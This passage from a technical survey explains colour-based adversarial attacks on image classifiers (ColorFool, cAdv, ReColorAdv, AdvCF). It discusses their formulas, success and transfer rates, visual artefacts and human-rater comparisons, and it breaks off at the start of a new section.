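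Agarla and Cavallaro (2024), the second of whom also co-wrote *ColorFool*, report figures in *GLoFool* that help test this explanation. They attacked four networks with both methods and measured the average colour difference (distance in CIELAB) between the original and altered images. ConvNeXt-L and DeiT-B are recent networks and much harder to fool than the other two. The transfer column gives the average over the three networks not attacked (own arithmetic).

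| Attacked network | Colour difference: ColorFool / hue shift | Transfer: ColorFool / hue shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27.3 / 35.2 | 8.7% / 19.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 28.9 / 36.7 | 14.9% / 26.8% |
| DeiT-B | 41.4 / 41.1 | 28.9% / 31.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 43.9 / 40.6 | 36.7% / 36.7% |

Against the two easier networks, ColorFool made smaller colour changes than the hue shift and transferred about half as often. Against the two harder networks, it needed changes as large as the hue shift's, and the gap in transfer nearly vanished. The transfer rates must include images from failed attacks, since more of the images made for ConvNeXt-L fooled ResNet-18 (52.2%) than fooled ConvNeXt-L itself (50.7%). A search that runs out of trials has reached full strength, so these failures probably raise both the colour difference and the transfer rate, which is still consistent with larger colour changes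 transferring better.

The size of the colour changes alone can't explain how well an attack transfers. Agarla and Cavallaro's own attack, in the version they tuned for image quality, fooled Inception-v3 with 31.9% of the images made for ResNet-18. The hue shift fooled it with 24.7%, even though its average colour difference was larger (35.2 against 22.4). Their attack first applies filters that alter contrast, brightness and sharpness, and the hue shift also changes perceived lightness. ColorFool doesn't change lightness (L), which may limit its transfer as much as its smaller colour changes do. An experiment that varied lightness and colour separately would help to settle this.

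### Does the result depend on luck?

Each run draws different colours, so one run might succeed where another fails. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the attack against ResNet-50 on 13 ImageNet photographs from different classes, 500 times each.

Some images fooled the network on every run. For these, the median number of trials was low and varied little between runs. Most runs on a given image also ended in the same wrong class, possibly because one neighbouring class lies much closer to the original colours than the others. A search that starts with small colour shifts and gradually enlarges them would usually reach that class first.

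A failed run on a borderline image is therefore worth repeating for the attacker, but repetition is a poor way to get a different wrong label. Thirteen photographs are too few to show how common borderline images are, and the test covered only one network.

### Where the artefacts come from

ColorFool's four categories leave out many things with familiar colours, such as bread, brick, snow and bananas. The category for people does not cover dogs, so a dog's coat can turn violet. Zhao and colleagues inspected the images by hand and found that ColorFool usually produced unrealistic colours in areas its rules did not cover.

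Shifting a and b tints white and grey objects, whereas a pure hue rotation leaves them neutral. The tint is even within each region because all its pixels move by the same amount, so small differences between neighbouring pixels stay small. Except where clipping interferes, this avoids the coloured speckles that appear on a grey wall when the hue-shift attack raises its saturation.

The colour shift applies in full inside a mask and not at all one pixel outside it, so any segmentation error creates a visible border between two colours. If the mask for a person misses part of an arm, that part changes colour with the wall, and if the mask extends too far, the person gets an outline of the old wall colour. Tree branches against the sky are even harder to handle, because the patches of sky between them may fall inside the vegetation mask and turn green or yellow. Zhao and colleagues also noticed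 similar segmentation artefacts in their inspection.

A correct mask can also leave an odd border. Light reflected from a red carpet tints the bottom of a white wall faintly red. If ColorFool turns the carpet blue and recolours the wall separately, the tint no longer matches the carpet, because ColorFool doesn't adjust the colour of reflected light.

Converting back to RGB causes a different fault. Ordinary displays can show only part of the CIELAB space. Overall, a ranges from about −86 to 98 and b from about −108 to 94, but at most lightness levels the range is much narrower. ColorFool draws its shifts without regard to these limits, and the conversion then clips any RGB value that is out of range, which changes lightness as well as colour.

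ColorFool keeps lightness (L) fixed only when the screen can show the shifted colour. Pale and dark surfaces change lightness most easily because they can take the least added colour before the display clips it. Suppose a nearly white wall has a lightness of 95 and the soft shadows on it have a lightness of 90. Shifting both by +80 in a and −80 in b would require more red and blue light than the display can produce. Clipping leaves a pale magenta with a lightness of about 83 for the wall and 80 for the shadows (own arithmetic), so the wall darkens and the contrast of the shadows drops from 5 units to 3. A shift of +60 in a and −60 in b turns a near-black with a lightness of 10 into a dark violet with a lightness of about 15.

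### The critics' case

Zhao et al. and Yuan et al. criticised ColorFool while presenting rival attacks, but several of their objections follow directly from how it works.

Both groups object to the hand-picked categories. Yuan and colleagues say that the choice depends largely on the authors' intuition, which varies from person to person, and that colours outside those categories are uncontrolled. Zhao and colleagues add that the result depends strongly on the quality of the segmentation. These points are hard to dispute. Adding protected categories would help with dogs and bananas, but somebody would have to write a colour range for each one. The sunset example shows that even a simple range can easily be wrong.

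Yuan and colleagues also argue that earlier colour attacks, including ColorFool, transfer poorly because they sacrifice flexibility to look natural. Removing the regional limits in ColorFool-r barely improved transfer, which is evidence against those limits being the cause. The gradual scaling, which also helps keep changes small, is a more plausible explanation.

For evidence of how ColorFool's images look, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues rely on their own examples and on good scores from NIMA, a network that rates image quality. Zhao and colleagues asked people which of two altered images they would choose to share on social media. The raters preferred each of three gradient-based colour attacks to ColorFool, in 60.1% to 74.0% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, AdvCF, had the narrowest margin.

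Zhao and colleagues' final criticism is that random search wastes trials. In their test, ColorFool fooled Inception-V3 on 60.2% of images with a limit of 500 trials, and it took longer per image than any other attack they timed. The three gradient-based colour attacks succeeded on 88.7% to 93.0% of images. Yuan and colleagues measured 84.1% for ColorFool on the same type of network, and Agarla and Cavallaro measured 82.3%, so the 60.2% looks low, possibly because of the trial limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing success on the attacked network is unfair to ColorFool because it doesn't use gradients. For a cleaner comparison, they replaced the gradient steps in their own method with random draws from the same range of settings. The random version was much weaker, even with ten times as many trials.

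The objection to random search is weaker when the attacker can't obtain gradients. Agarla and Cavallaro kept random search in their 2024 attack but dropped the four categories. They cite Yuan and colleagues for the view that attacks on specific categories lack transferability. They divide the image without regard to what the regions contain, then give each region its own random shift in a and b, within a radius that grows with every trial to a maximum of 64 or 128 units, depending on the version. The attack has no special protection for people, so faces can change colour too.

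## cAdv: recolouring with a pretrained colourisation network

ColorFool depends on a hand-written list of familiar colours. cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, instead uses a neural network that learned to colour black-and-white pictures from more than a million photographs. The attacker keeps the image's lightness channel (L), discards its colours and has the network fill in new ones, steering it until the classifier returns the label the attacker wants. The steering requires gradients, so cAdv is a white-box attack. The same paper also presents tAdv, an attack on texture.

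### Why colourisation has many right answers

A colourisation network takes a black-and-white photograph and outputs plausible colours for it. Training examples are easy to obtain, because any colour photograph provides both the input (its L channel) and the target output (its a and b channels).

Vitoria, Raad and Ballester (2019), in *ChromaGAN*, call colourisation an ill-posed problem with multiple correct solutions. Grass is nearly always green, but a T-shirt in a black-and-white photograph could have been red, blue or green, and its lightness doesn't determine which. Bhattad and colleagues hypothesise that some natural colouring of a given picture will also fool the classifier, and that an attacker can find it by searching.

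This ambiguity makes the networks hard to train. Suppose half of all shirts of some type are red, with a = 60 and b = 40, and half are blue, with a = 10 and b = −50. A network that minimises squared error does best by always predicting the average, a = 35 and b = −5, a dull mauve that none of the shirts has. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, avoided this averaging by training their network to choose among colours, as a classification task. People who were shown real photographs and the network's versions mistook the network's versions for the real ones in 32% of trials.

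### The network behind the attack

cAdv uses a later network, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, built for people who want a say in the result. The user clicks on a few spots and picks a colour for each, and the network colours the rest of the picture to match. It has three inputs:

- the L channel, with one number per pixel
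- the colour hints, with an a and a b value per pixel, most of them empty
- a mask, which is 1 wherever there is a hint and 0 everywhere else.

The network needs the mask to distinguish a grey hint from no hint, because both have a = b = 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and simulated the user's hints by revealing the true colours at random spots. A typical photograph came with seven or eight hints, mostly near the centre, each the average colour of a patch between 1×1 and 9×9 pixels. For 1% of the photographs they revealed every colour, to teach the network to copy its hints when it had a full set. It learned to do this with a typical error of about 3 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with about 15 steps when it had no hints (own arithmetic from their published error measure).

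Besides a and b, the network outputs a set of probabilities for each part of the image. Zhang and colleagues divided the plane of a and b into 313 bins of 10×10 units, and each probability is the chance that the true colour falls in a given bin. They added this output so that their software could suggest colours to the user, but it is also useful to an attacker.

The network follows even absurd colour hints, which affects how natural cAdv's images can look. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, three green spots on an actor's face turned the whole face green. They conclude that the network selects an appropriate colour only where there are no hints nearby. An attacker who controls the hints can therefore override what the network has learned about natural colours.

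People can often detect the network's colours even without an attack. When they saw a real photograph and the network's version for one second each, they mistook the network's version for the real one in 18.6% of trials if the network had no hints, and in 30.0% if novices had spent a minute placing hints with the help of the suggested colours. A perfect colouring would score 50%. However, cAdv has the advantage of taking its hints from the original picture.

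### Changing the weights or changing the hints

Write $C(L, h, m; \theta)$ for the picture that the colourisation network produces from the lightness $L$, the hints $h$ and the mask $m$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Let $J(\cdot, t)$ be the classifier's error on the label $t$ that the attacker wants. Bhattad and colleagues tried two attacks. One changes the weights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} J\big(C(L, h, m; \theta),\, t\big).$$

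The other leaves the weights alone and changes the hints and the mask:

$$h^*, m^* = \arg\min_{h,\, m} J\big(C(L, h, m; \theta),\, t\big).$$

Both methods use backpropagation and leave the classifier unchanged. The attacker computes how the classifier's error depends on the picture's colours, and how those colours depend on the colourisation network's weights or the hints, then adjusts the weights or hints slightly to lower the error.

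Changing the weights amounts to retraining the colourisation network on a single picture, solely to fool the classifier. Nothing in the formula rewards natural colours, so the network can lose what it learned from photographs. Bhattad and colleagues found this version the easiest to optimise, but its colours are strong and unrealistic. Giving the network true colours as hints doesn't help, because it learns to ignore them.

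With the weights frozen, the network still colours pictures as it did before, and the results look much more natural. Changing only the hints or only the mask also works but takes a long time. Bhattad and colleagues chose to change both together. They use Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and stop when the classifier gives the target label and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one iteration to the next.

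Even with the network frozen, the attacker can adjust many values. For a 224×224 image, a common input size for classifiers, the hints and mask together hold 150,528 numbers, as many as the RGB image itself (own arithmetic), compared with two for the hue shift. The network's response to the hints constrains cAdv's colours, but this constraint weakens as the number of hints grows. When every pixel has its own hint, the network mostly copies the hints, and the attack comes close to editing each pixel's a and b values directly.

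Bhattad and colleagues don't explain how they handle the mask. Its entries are supposed to be 0 or 1, but a gradient method moving between them in small steps has to pass through the values in between. The simplest solution would be to allow fractions, which the network would accept even though it wasn't trained on any.

If cAdv does this, the attack may consist largely of very faint hints spread over the picture. Adam changes each number by roughly the learning rate per step, so a mask entry that starts at 0 would be no higher than about 0.1 after 1,000 steps (own arithmetic). Training on photographs does not guarantee that the network will produce natural colours from such unusual hints.

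Some later descriptions of cAdv cover only the abandoned variant. In the ColorFool paper, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the attack as fine-tuning the colourisation model for each image, and their formula minimises over the model's weights. They also mention a demanding training phase, but an attacker can download the network that Zhang and colleagues trained. Their warning that badly set hints may severely distort the colours does apply to the adopted variant. They left cAdv out of their experiments because no code was available at the time.

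### Deciding which colours to keep

People notice a pink road more readily than a pink umbrella. ColorFool handles such differences with hand-written categories, while Bhattad and colleagues estimate them from the colourisation network's own uncertainty:

1. Smooth the image's a and b channels with a Gaussian filter ($\sigma = 3$), which blurs away fine detail.
2. Sort the pixels into eight groups of similar colour, using the k-means clustering algorithm.
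3. For each pixel, take the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{313}$ that the network gives the colour bins, and compute their entropy:

$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{313} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

4. Average the entropy over each group.
5. Take hints from the original colours at random places in the $k$ groups with the lowest average.

Entropy measures how uncertain the network is about a colour. If it gave all 313 bins equal probability, the entropy would be 8.3 bits. The lowest entropy in its training targets is about 1.9 bits rather than zero, because Zhang and colleagues spread each true colour over its ten nearest bins (own arithmetic, for a colour in the middle of a bin). For an umbrella that could equally well be any of four very different colours, the entropy is 2 bits higher. For a road, which the network predicts to be grey, it should stay near the minimum. The attack therefore gives the road grey hints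 and lets the umbrella change colour.

cAdv covers far more than ColorFool's four categories. If bananas are yellow and snow is white in the training photographs, the entropy will be low for both, without anyone having to write a rule. It also handles a red sunset better than ColorFool does, because a hint taken from the sunset is red.

The grouping is a weak point because k-means sorts pixels by colour, not by object. A grey car on a grey road ends up in the same group as the road. The network's colour predictions have fairly low entropy for the road and high entropy for the car's paint, and the group average hides this difference. Skin can likewise share a group with sand or pale wood. If that group's average entropy is too high, the person's face gets no hints, and only what the network learned about faces in training keeps it a normal colour.

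The optimiser can also change the hints from their starting values, and no term in the formula penalises it for moving them away from the true colour. The hints therefore give weaker protection than ColorFool's rule for people.

### The number of groups and hints

With $k = 1$, all the hints come from the group whose colours are easiest for the network to predict, and the rest of the picture can change freely. Taking hints from every group, with $k = 8$, keeps the result closer to the original. Bhattad and colleagues chose $k = 4$ with 50 hints. In their tests, larger colour changes transferred and survived defences better, but looked slightly less realistic to paid raters.

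The changes are large at every setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the biggest change to any single value averages 0.489 at $k = 2$ and 0.425 at $k = 8$, a drop of 13%. The average $L_2$ distance, which reflects the change across the whole picture, falls by 40% (own arithmetic). Hints from more groups therefore reduce the overall change much more than they reduce the biggest change to any single value.

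More hints also bring the colours closer to the original, but at 500 hints the images look worse. Bhattad and colleagues explain that too many hints constrain the search for colours that fool the classifier. The attack still has to reach its target label, so it presumably uses harsher colours where the hints leave it free to change them. The number of hints hardly affects the success rate on the attacked network, which for a ResNet-50 was 99.78% with 25 or 50 hints and 99.44% with 100.

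Their measurements for separate classes offer some evidence that the attack makes smaller changes to things with predictable colours. At $k = 4$, the largest change averages 0.38 for photographs of four animals (tarantula, merganser, nautilus and hyena) and 0.53 for four man-made things (beacon, golf cart, photocopier and umbrella). The norm-bounded attack BIM shows the opposite pattern on the same classes, averaging 0.058 for the animals and 0.045 for the man-made things (own arithmetic). The difference for cAdv is what one would expect if the entropy method works, because animals have fairly fixed colours and manufactured goods come in many. However, ten classes are a small sample, and the comparison was not designed to test this.

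### Success and transfer

Bhattad and colleagues took the test images from ten ImageNet classes that they chose to be clearly different: the eight above plus pretzel and sandbar. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks using cAdv, with $k = 4$ and 50 hints, and using BIM for comparison.

| Attack | Network attacked | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on DenseNet-121 | Tested on VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
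| cAdv | ResNet-50 | 99.78% | 28.56% | 31.00% |
| cAdv | DenseNet-121 | 18.13% | 99.83% | 29.43% |
| cAdv | VGG19 | 22.94% | 26.39% | 100.00% |
| BIM | ResNet-50 | 100.00% | 17.33% | 12.95% |

Bhattad and colleagues give the first figure as 99.78% in one table and 99.83% in another. Most of their percentages are multiples of 1/1,800, which would fit 200 images each attacked towards the nine other classes (own inference). If so, the two figures probably correspond to four and three failures out of 1,800 attempts.

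A success rate close to 100% is normal for a targeted white-box attack, as the BIM row shows, so it isn't evidence that classifiers are especially weak on colour. The contrast with the targeted hue shift, which almost always failed on similar images, is more informative. Unlike the hue shift, cAdv uses gradients and can give different parts of the picture different colours.

The transfer rates are harder to interpret because Bhattad and colleagues don't specify whether an image has to produce the target label on the second network or just any wrong label. They probably counted any wrong label, since targeted BIM images rarely produce their target label on another network. In that case, the rates include some images that the second network would have misclassified without the attack. Each of the three networks misclassifies about a quarter of unmodified ImageNet images, though probably a smaller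 share of those that the first network classified correctly.

BIM gives a rough idea of this background. Its images look almost the same as the originals, so its 17.33% on DenseNet-121 probably includes most of the errors the network would have made anyway. cAdv clearly improves on BIM, by 11 percentage points on DenseNet-121 and 18 on VGG19, but around seven in ten of the images made for ResNet-50 still fail to fool either of the other networks. An attacker who can't obtain the target's gradients would succeed much less often with cAdv than the figures near 100% suggest.

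In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Sahay adapted the idea to vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. He replaced the colourisation network with ColTran, also a transformer, and reports success rates of 91.97% to 93.14% on three vision transformers and 90.02% on a hybrid of a transformer and a ResNet-50. His formulas leave it unclear how much of the change comes from ColTran, because the update he gives adds a signed step to the image, as BIM does. He acknowledges losing some control over how far the colours change. He found that the largest changes made the pictures look less like photographs, and left a study with human raters for later.

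### Green for golf carts, blue for fish

In the abandoned variant, Bhattad and colleagues changed the network's weights and gave it no hints. The new colours often resembled those of the target class. Targeting "golf cart" tinted the whole image green, and photographs of golf carts usually contain plenty of grass. Targeting "tench", a type of fish, turned a grey road blue and tinted the rest of the picture, although the car on the road remained plainly visible.

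They suggest that the blue made the classifier treat the picture as a tench in the sea. Tench live in fresh water, but blue could still count as evidence for a fish if many of the fish photographs in the training set contain blue water. The optimiser found these tints by following the classifier's gradients, so they hint at what the classifier has learned.

It is a weak hint, because the evidence is a handful of pictures and the tint may not be what changes the label. A recoloured picture also contains faint local variations, which might change the label while the tint is incidental. Applying the same uniform green to many ordinary photographs and counting how often the classifier labels them "golf cart" would test whether the tint alone is enough. Bhattad and colleagues left further exploration to future work.

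Colour association can't account for all of cAdv's success. When the attacker changes both the hints and the mask, the tints are less pronounced, yet the attack still makes the classifier predict the target class almost every time.

### Changing a caption

Bhattad and colleagues also attacked a network that writes captions. The task is harder than changing a class label when the attacker wants to change one word and keep the rest of the sentence. They add up the network's error on every word of the desired caption:

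$$\sum_{w} J\big(F(x)_w,\, t_w\big),$$

where $F(x)_w$ is the network's prediction for word $w$ and $t_w$ is the word the attacker wants there. An unwanted change elsewhere in the sentence raises this total just as a failure to change the chosen word does. The attack stops when the network produces the desired caption and keeps producing it.

The cAdv paper used photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned pictures, and changed the second word of the caption to "dog" or "bird". In another example, "stop sign" became "cat sitting". The paper describes the results as free of visible artefacts but gives examples rather than a success rate.

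For the captioning task, the attack starts with hints at every pixel, all in the original colours. The colourisation network therefore almost reproduces the original photograph at first, and the attack has to make only the changes that the new caption requires. This helps the pictures look realistic, but it also lets the attacker control the hint at each pixel, and the network's knowledge of natural colours matters least when every pixel has a hint.

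### Stains, seams and spreading colours

cAdv keeps L fixed, so any colour border that it adds to an evenly lit surface has the same lightness on both sides. Bhattad and colleagues observed blobs of this type, called isoluminant, in the images from all their methods. On a road, such a blob would look like a coloured stain or a patch of tinted light.

Zhang and colleagues note that colour almost never changes in natural images without a change in lightness. A red car in front of a green hedge, for example, nearly always differs from it in lightness as well as colour. Bhattad and colleagues conjecture that a classifier trained on ImageNet has probably never seen isoluminant colours, and that cAdv might be exploiting this gap, but they didn't test the idea.

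Such a test would have to separate the effect of the borders from that of the colours themselves. Colour changes can cause errors without any new borders, as the simulated magenta film did. Unlike the film, though, cAdv makes the classifier give one particular wrong answer, and unfamiliar borders could well help with that. One approach would be to train a classifier on pictures with random isoluminant blobs. If the conjecture is right, cAdv should then need larger colour changes to succeed.

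The blobs are smooth when the network has only one colour to spread across a surface, but conflicting hints produce a harsher artefact. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a grey square on a black background. One blue hint turned the whole square blue, but adding a red hint produced a crooked seam between the two colours where the picture had no edge. Green and pink hints produced a sharper seam, and the effect was similar in natural photographs. cAdv creates the same conflict whenever a hint specifies the road's true grey and the attack needs a different colour a few pixels away. This may be another reason 500 hints look worse than 50.

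Colours can also spread too far or not far enough. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the colour a user chose for a pair of jeans leaked into the background. In another, a green hint in the top right corner did not spread to the top left. A user can usually fix both faults by adding more hints. cAdv's optimisation does not favour fixing them unless the classifier's answer depends on it.

Very pale and very dark surfaces should look better after cAdv than after ColorFool, which can give them colours that no display can show. The colourisation network was trained on real photographs, in which near-white pixels never have strong colours, and its internal connections pass the lightness directly to its later layers. It will therefore rarely produce a vivid purple at a lightness of 95.

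Colours are reproduced less accurately for small objects. The network receives the original colours only through the hints, so a red berry, a brake light or a coloured logo without a hint loses its original colour before the attack has changed anything. The network may still predict the brake light's colour correctly, but it has no basis for predicting the logo's, which is likely to come out as a muted version of the surrounding colour.

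## Colour curves and mappings optimised by gradient

ReColorAdv and AdvCF are two other gradient-based attacks. They apply one rule to the whole image, as the hue shift does, so unlike cAdv they need no colourisation network. ReColorAdv, by Laidlaw and Feizi, uses a function that maps every colour in the image to a new one. AdvCF, by Zhao, Liu and Larson, adjusts the red, green and blue values with curves like those in photo-editing software. Both are white-box attacks, and both have far too many parameters for random search to work well.

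### ReColorAdv: a map of colour space

ReColorAdv's function $f$ takes a colour with three coordinates, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and returns another colour. The hue shift is a special case, $f(h, s, v) = (h + \delta_H,\ s + \delta_S,\ v)$. To allow many more functions, Laidlaw and Feizi lay a grid of points over the colour space and use an optimiser to set a new colour for each point. A colour between grid points changes by a weighted average of the changes at the eight corners of the cube around it. Along a single axis, a colour 30% of the way from one point to the next gets 70% of the first point's change and 30% of the second's.

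The attack solves

$$\min_f\ L_{\text{adv}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sum_{g' \in N(g)} \big\|(f(g) - g) - (f(g') - g')\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(g)_i - g_i| \le \epsilon_i,$$

where $g$ runs over the grid points, $N(g)$ is the set of a point's neighbours, and $i$ runs over the three colour coordinates. The first term measures how far the original label $y$ is ahead of its closest rival. With $Z_i$ for the classifier's raw score for label $i$,

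$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i,\ 0\Big),$$

which reaches zero as soon as another label catches up. (Laidlaw and Feizi's printed formula subtracts the scores the other way round, which would suit a target label. Zhao and colleagues give them in this order.)

The second term is a smoothness penalty, which grows when neighbouring grid points move in different directions. If the attack lightens green, it should lighten yellow-green too. The limits $\epsilon_i$ cap the change at every grid point. Changes between grid points are averages of the changes at those points, so they stay within the limits too.

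In CIELUV the grid has 16 levels of L and 32 each of U and V, so neighbouring points on the U axis are about 0.03 apart (own arithmetic). The cap lets each point move by 0.06, so on its own it would allow ugly results such as two similar colours swapping places. The smoothness term makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out. Laidlaw and Feizi kept the grid coarser in L because a finer one sometimes recoloured light and dark versions of the same hue very differently, for example by turning the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

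This grid holds 49,152 adjustable numbers (own arithmetic), about a third as many as cAdv's hints and mask for a 224×224 image. The count doesn't grow with image size, and a typical photograph uses only part of the grid.

### Why CIELUV, and how well it works

Laidlaw and Feizi set the cap to 0.1 in RGB, about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, and to 0.06 in CIELUV. They scale L from a range of 100 units and U and V from a range of 200 each, so by my calculation 0.06 should allow changes of 6 units in L and 12 in U and V. They report 3 for U and V, which doesn't match their scaling.

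On CIFAR-10, with 300 optimisation steps per image, the attack reduced a ResNet-32 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9% in its RGB version and to 3.0% in its CIELUV version. A norm-bounded attack with a limit of 8/255 reduced it to 0.0%, so being able to change each pixel separately is still more effective than being able to make larger changes.

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack was stronger in some other colour spaces than in CIELUV. In an appendix, they report that it left the network 4.4% accurate in CIELUV, 2.6% in YPbPr (a colour space from video engineering) and 2.1% in an approximate form of HSV. These figures don't rank the spaces fairly, because the same numerical cap permits different colour changes in each. The main reason to use CIELUV is appearance, since its distances match perceived differences better. Laidlaw and Feizi illustrate this with a picture in which the RGB version leaves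 bright green artefacts and the CIELUV version doesn't.

They also prove that adding small pixel-by-pixel changes to a global recolouring can produce images that neither method can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have a value of 0.8, the global recolouring can darken the image by up to 10%, and each pixel change is at most 0.03. Darkening both pixels to 0.72 and then raising one by 0.03 gives 0.75 and 0.72. The global recolouring can't produce this pair because it gives equal pixels the same new value, and the pixel changes can't because the second pixel has moved by 0.08, which is over the 0.03 limit. The combination matters most against networks trained to resist attacks, since ReColorAdv alone defeats an ordinary network.

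### AdvCF: a curve for each channel

ReColorAdv computes each new colour from all three coordinates of the old one. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a simpler variant with a separate function for each channel, so that the new red value, for example, depends only on the old red value. This weakened the attack only slightly, raising the network's accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 9.3% in RGB and from 4.4% to 8.4% in CIELUV.

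AdvCF is a rule of this simpler type. Its curve comes from a 2018 system for retouching photographs automatically, and it imitates the "curves" tool in programs such as Photoshop and Lightroom. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into $K$ equal pieces, and each piece has a parameter $\theta_k$ that sets the steepness of the curve there. A value $x$ in piece $k$ becomes

$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{sum}}} + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \theta_i.$$

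The sum adds the heights of all the earlier pieces, and the last term adds the part of the current piece that lies below $x$.

Suppose $K = 4$ and a pixel has a red value of 0.6, which falls in the third piece (0.5 to 0.75). At the start every $\theta_k$ is 1/4, and the formula returns $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.6$, so the value doesn't change. Suppose the optimiser then changes $\theta$ to $(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, which sums to 2. The first two pieces contribute $0.5/2 = 0.25$. The pixel is 40% of the way through the third piece, which contributes $0.4 \times 1/2 = 0.2$. The new red value is 0.45, a quarter less than the original.

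Whatever the parameters, 0 stays 0, 1 stays 1, and a higher value never drops below a lower one. A colour therefore can't change if each of its channels is 0 or 1, as in black, white and pure yellow (1, 1, 0). An orange such as (1, 0.5, 0) can change because its green value is between 0 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues usually set $K = 64$, which gives the three curves 192 parameters in total (own arithmetic). The optimiser follows the gradient of the same kind of loss that ReColorAdv uses.

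### How the limits control strength

Zhao and colleagues controlled the strength of the filter in two ways. Their first preprint and the conference paper, *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), add a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda \sum_{k} \Big(\theta_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2,$$

which pulls the curve back towards a straight line. Lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 0 hardly affected success on the attacked network in Zhao and colleagues' preprint, where it rose from 92.4% to 93.9%. Transfer to VGG-16 rose much more, from 20.8% to 36.0%, but without any penalty the colours became unrealistic.

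The longer paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), replaced the penalty with a hard limit. After each step, the attack clips every parameter to the range from $1/K$ to $\epsilon/K$. Parameters start at the lower limit, so they can only rise from there. A piece of the curve still becomes flatter when the parameters of other pieces rise, because the formula divides by the sum of the parameters.

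Only the ratios between parameters matter, and $\epsilon$ is the largest ratio allowed. At $\epsilon = 1$ the curve can't leave the straight line. Above that, the furthest that any value can move is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon} - 1}{\sqrt{\epsilon} + 1},$$

which is 0.33 for $\epsilon = 4$, 0.6 for $\epsilon = 16$ and 0.78 for $\epsilon = 64$ (own derivation). The usual setting of 16 can thus take a dark 0.2 up to a bright 0.8. This is a loose limit by the standards of norm-bounded attacks, where a typical budget is 0.03. Zhao and colleagues argue that it needn't be tight, since the filter keeps colours uniform even when the changes are large.

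### Success and transfer

The table shows attacks on Inception-V3 at different strengths and how well they transfer to two networks that the attacker didn't use. The AdvCF row with the penalty comes from Zhao and colleagues' conference paper, and the other rows come from their longer paper. The transfer rates count only images that both networks had originally labelled the same way.

| Attack and setting | $L_2$ distance | Inception-V3 (attacked) | AlexNet | ResNet50 |
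|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, cap 16/255 | 18.9 | 79.3% | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| ReColorAdv, cap 51/255 | 47.5 | 89.2% | 31.2% | 15.6% |
| AdvCF, penalty $\lambda = 5$ | 40.6 | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% |
| AdvCF, limit $\epsilon = 8$, $K = 32$ | 69.8 | 80.0% | 51.8% | 26.6% |
| AdvCF, limit $\epsilon = 16$, $K = 64$ | 80.6 | 88.7% | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| cAdv, $k = 8$ | 20.5 | 91.8% | 30.1% | 11.3% |
| cAdv, $k = 4$ | 20.6 | 99.3% | 46.7% | 26.9% |

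ReColorAdv barely transfers with a cap close to its original one. Within each of the two global attacks, larger colour changes transfer better, as they seem to for ColorFool. AdvCF with the hard limit has the highest transfer in the table but also the largest colour changes, so the table doesn't show that curves are a better mechanism.

cAdv transfers well for the size of its changes. Its images are smaller (224×224 pixels against 299×299), which lowers the $L_2$ distance by about a quarter if the changes are otherwise alike (own arithmetic), but that is far from enough to explain the gap. Moving from $k = 8$ to $k = 4$ more than doubled its transfer to ResNet50 with almost no increase in distance, while the share of pixels it altered doubled from 41% to 83%. Where the colour changes fall evidently matters as well as their size.

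Zhao and colleagues found Inception-V3 the hardest of five networks to fool with AdvCF, both directly and by transfer. Direct attacks on the other four succeeded on 94.9% to 99.5% of images, but only 15.5% to 17.2% of the images made for those four fooled Inception-V3. AdvCF also works on networks that recognise scenes. On the Pixel Privacy photographs, Zhao and colleagues report a transfer success rate about 30 percentage points higher than ColorFool's.

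More pieces make the gradient attack stronger, since they allow finer colour changes, but they weakened Zhao and colleagues' random-search version.

### The user study

Zhao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the sharing comparison in which ColorFool came last. They first tuned the four attacks to transfer about equally well, arguing that visual quality has no common scale. To match AdvCF at $\epsilon = 16$, ReColorAdv needed a cap of 0.18 in CIELUV, three times the original, and cAdv needed $k = 2$.

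| Share of choices won | against ReColorAdv | against cAdv | against ColorFool | against AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 55.7% | – | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3% | 69.7% | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | 32.9% | 32.0% | 60.1% | – |
| ColorFool | 30.3% | 26.0% | – | 39.9% |

Their own attack came third. The workers preferred cAdv and ReColorAdv to it about two times in three.

The conference paper claimed more acceptable images and fewer artefacts than either of those two attacks, based on example pictures. Different settings probably explain part of the disagreement. The conference version of AdvCF used the penalty, and its $L_2$ distance was only half that of the version in the study. A weaker filter would presumably have been preferred in more comparisons, but it would also have transferred less. At equal transfer, AdvCF's images are less acceptable than those of the other two gradient-based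 attacks, and this comparison seems fairer than one based on a few pictures chosen by an attack's developers.

The result is an average over very different images. Zhao and colleagues show some images for which at least eight of ten workers chose AdvCF's version, and others for which at least eight rejected it.

### Objects that must change together

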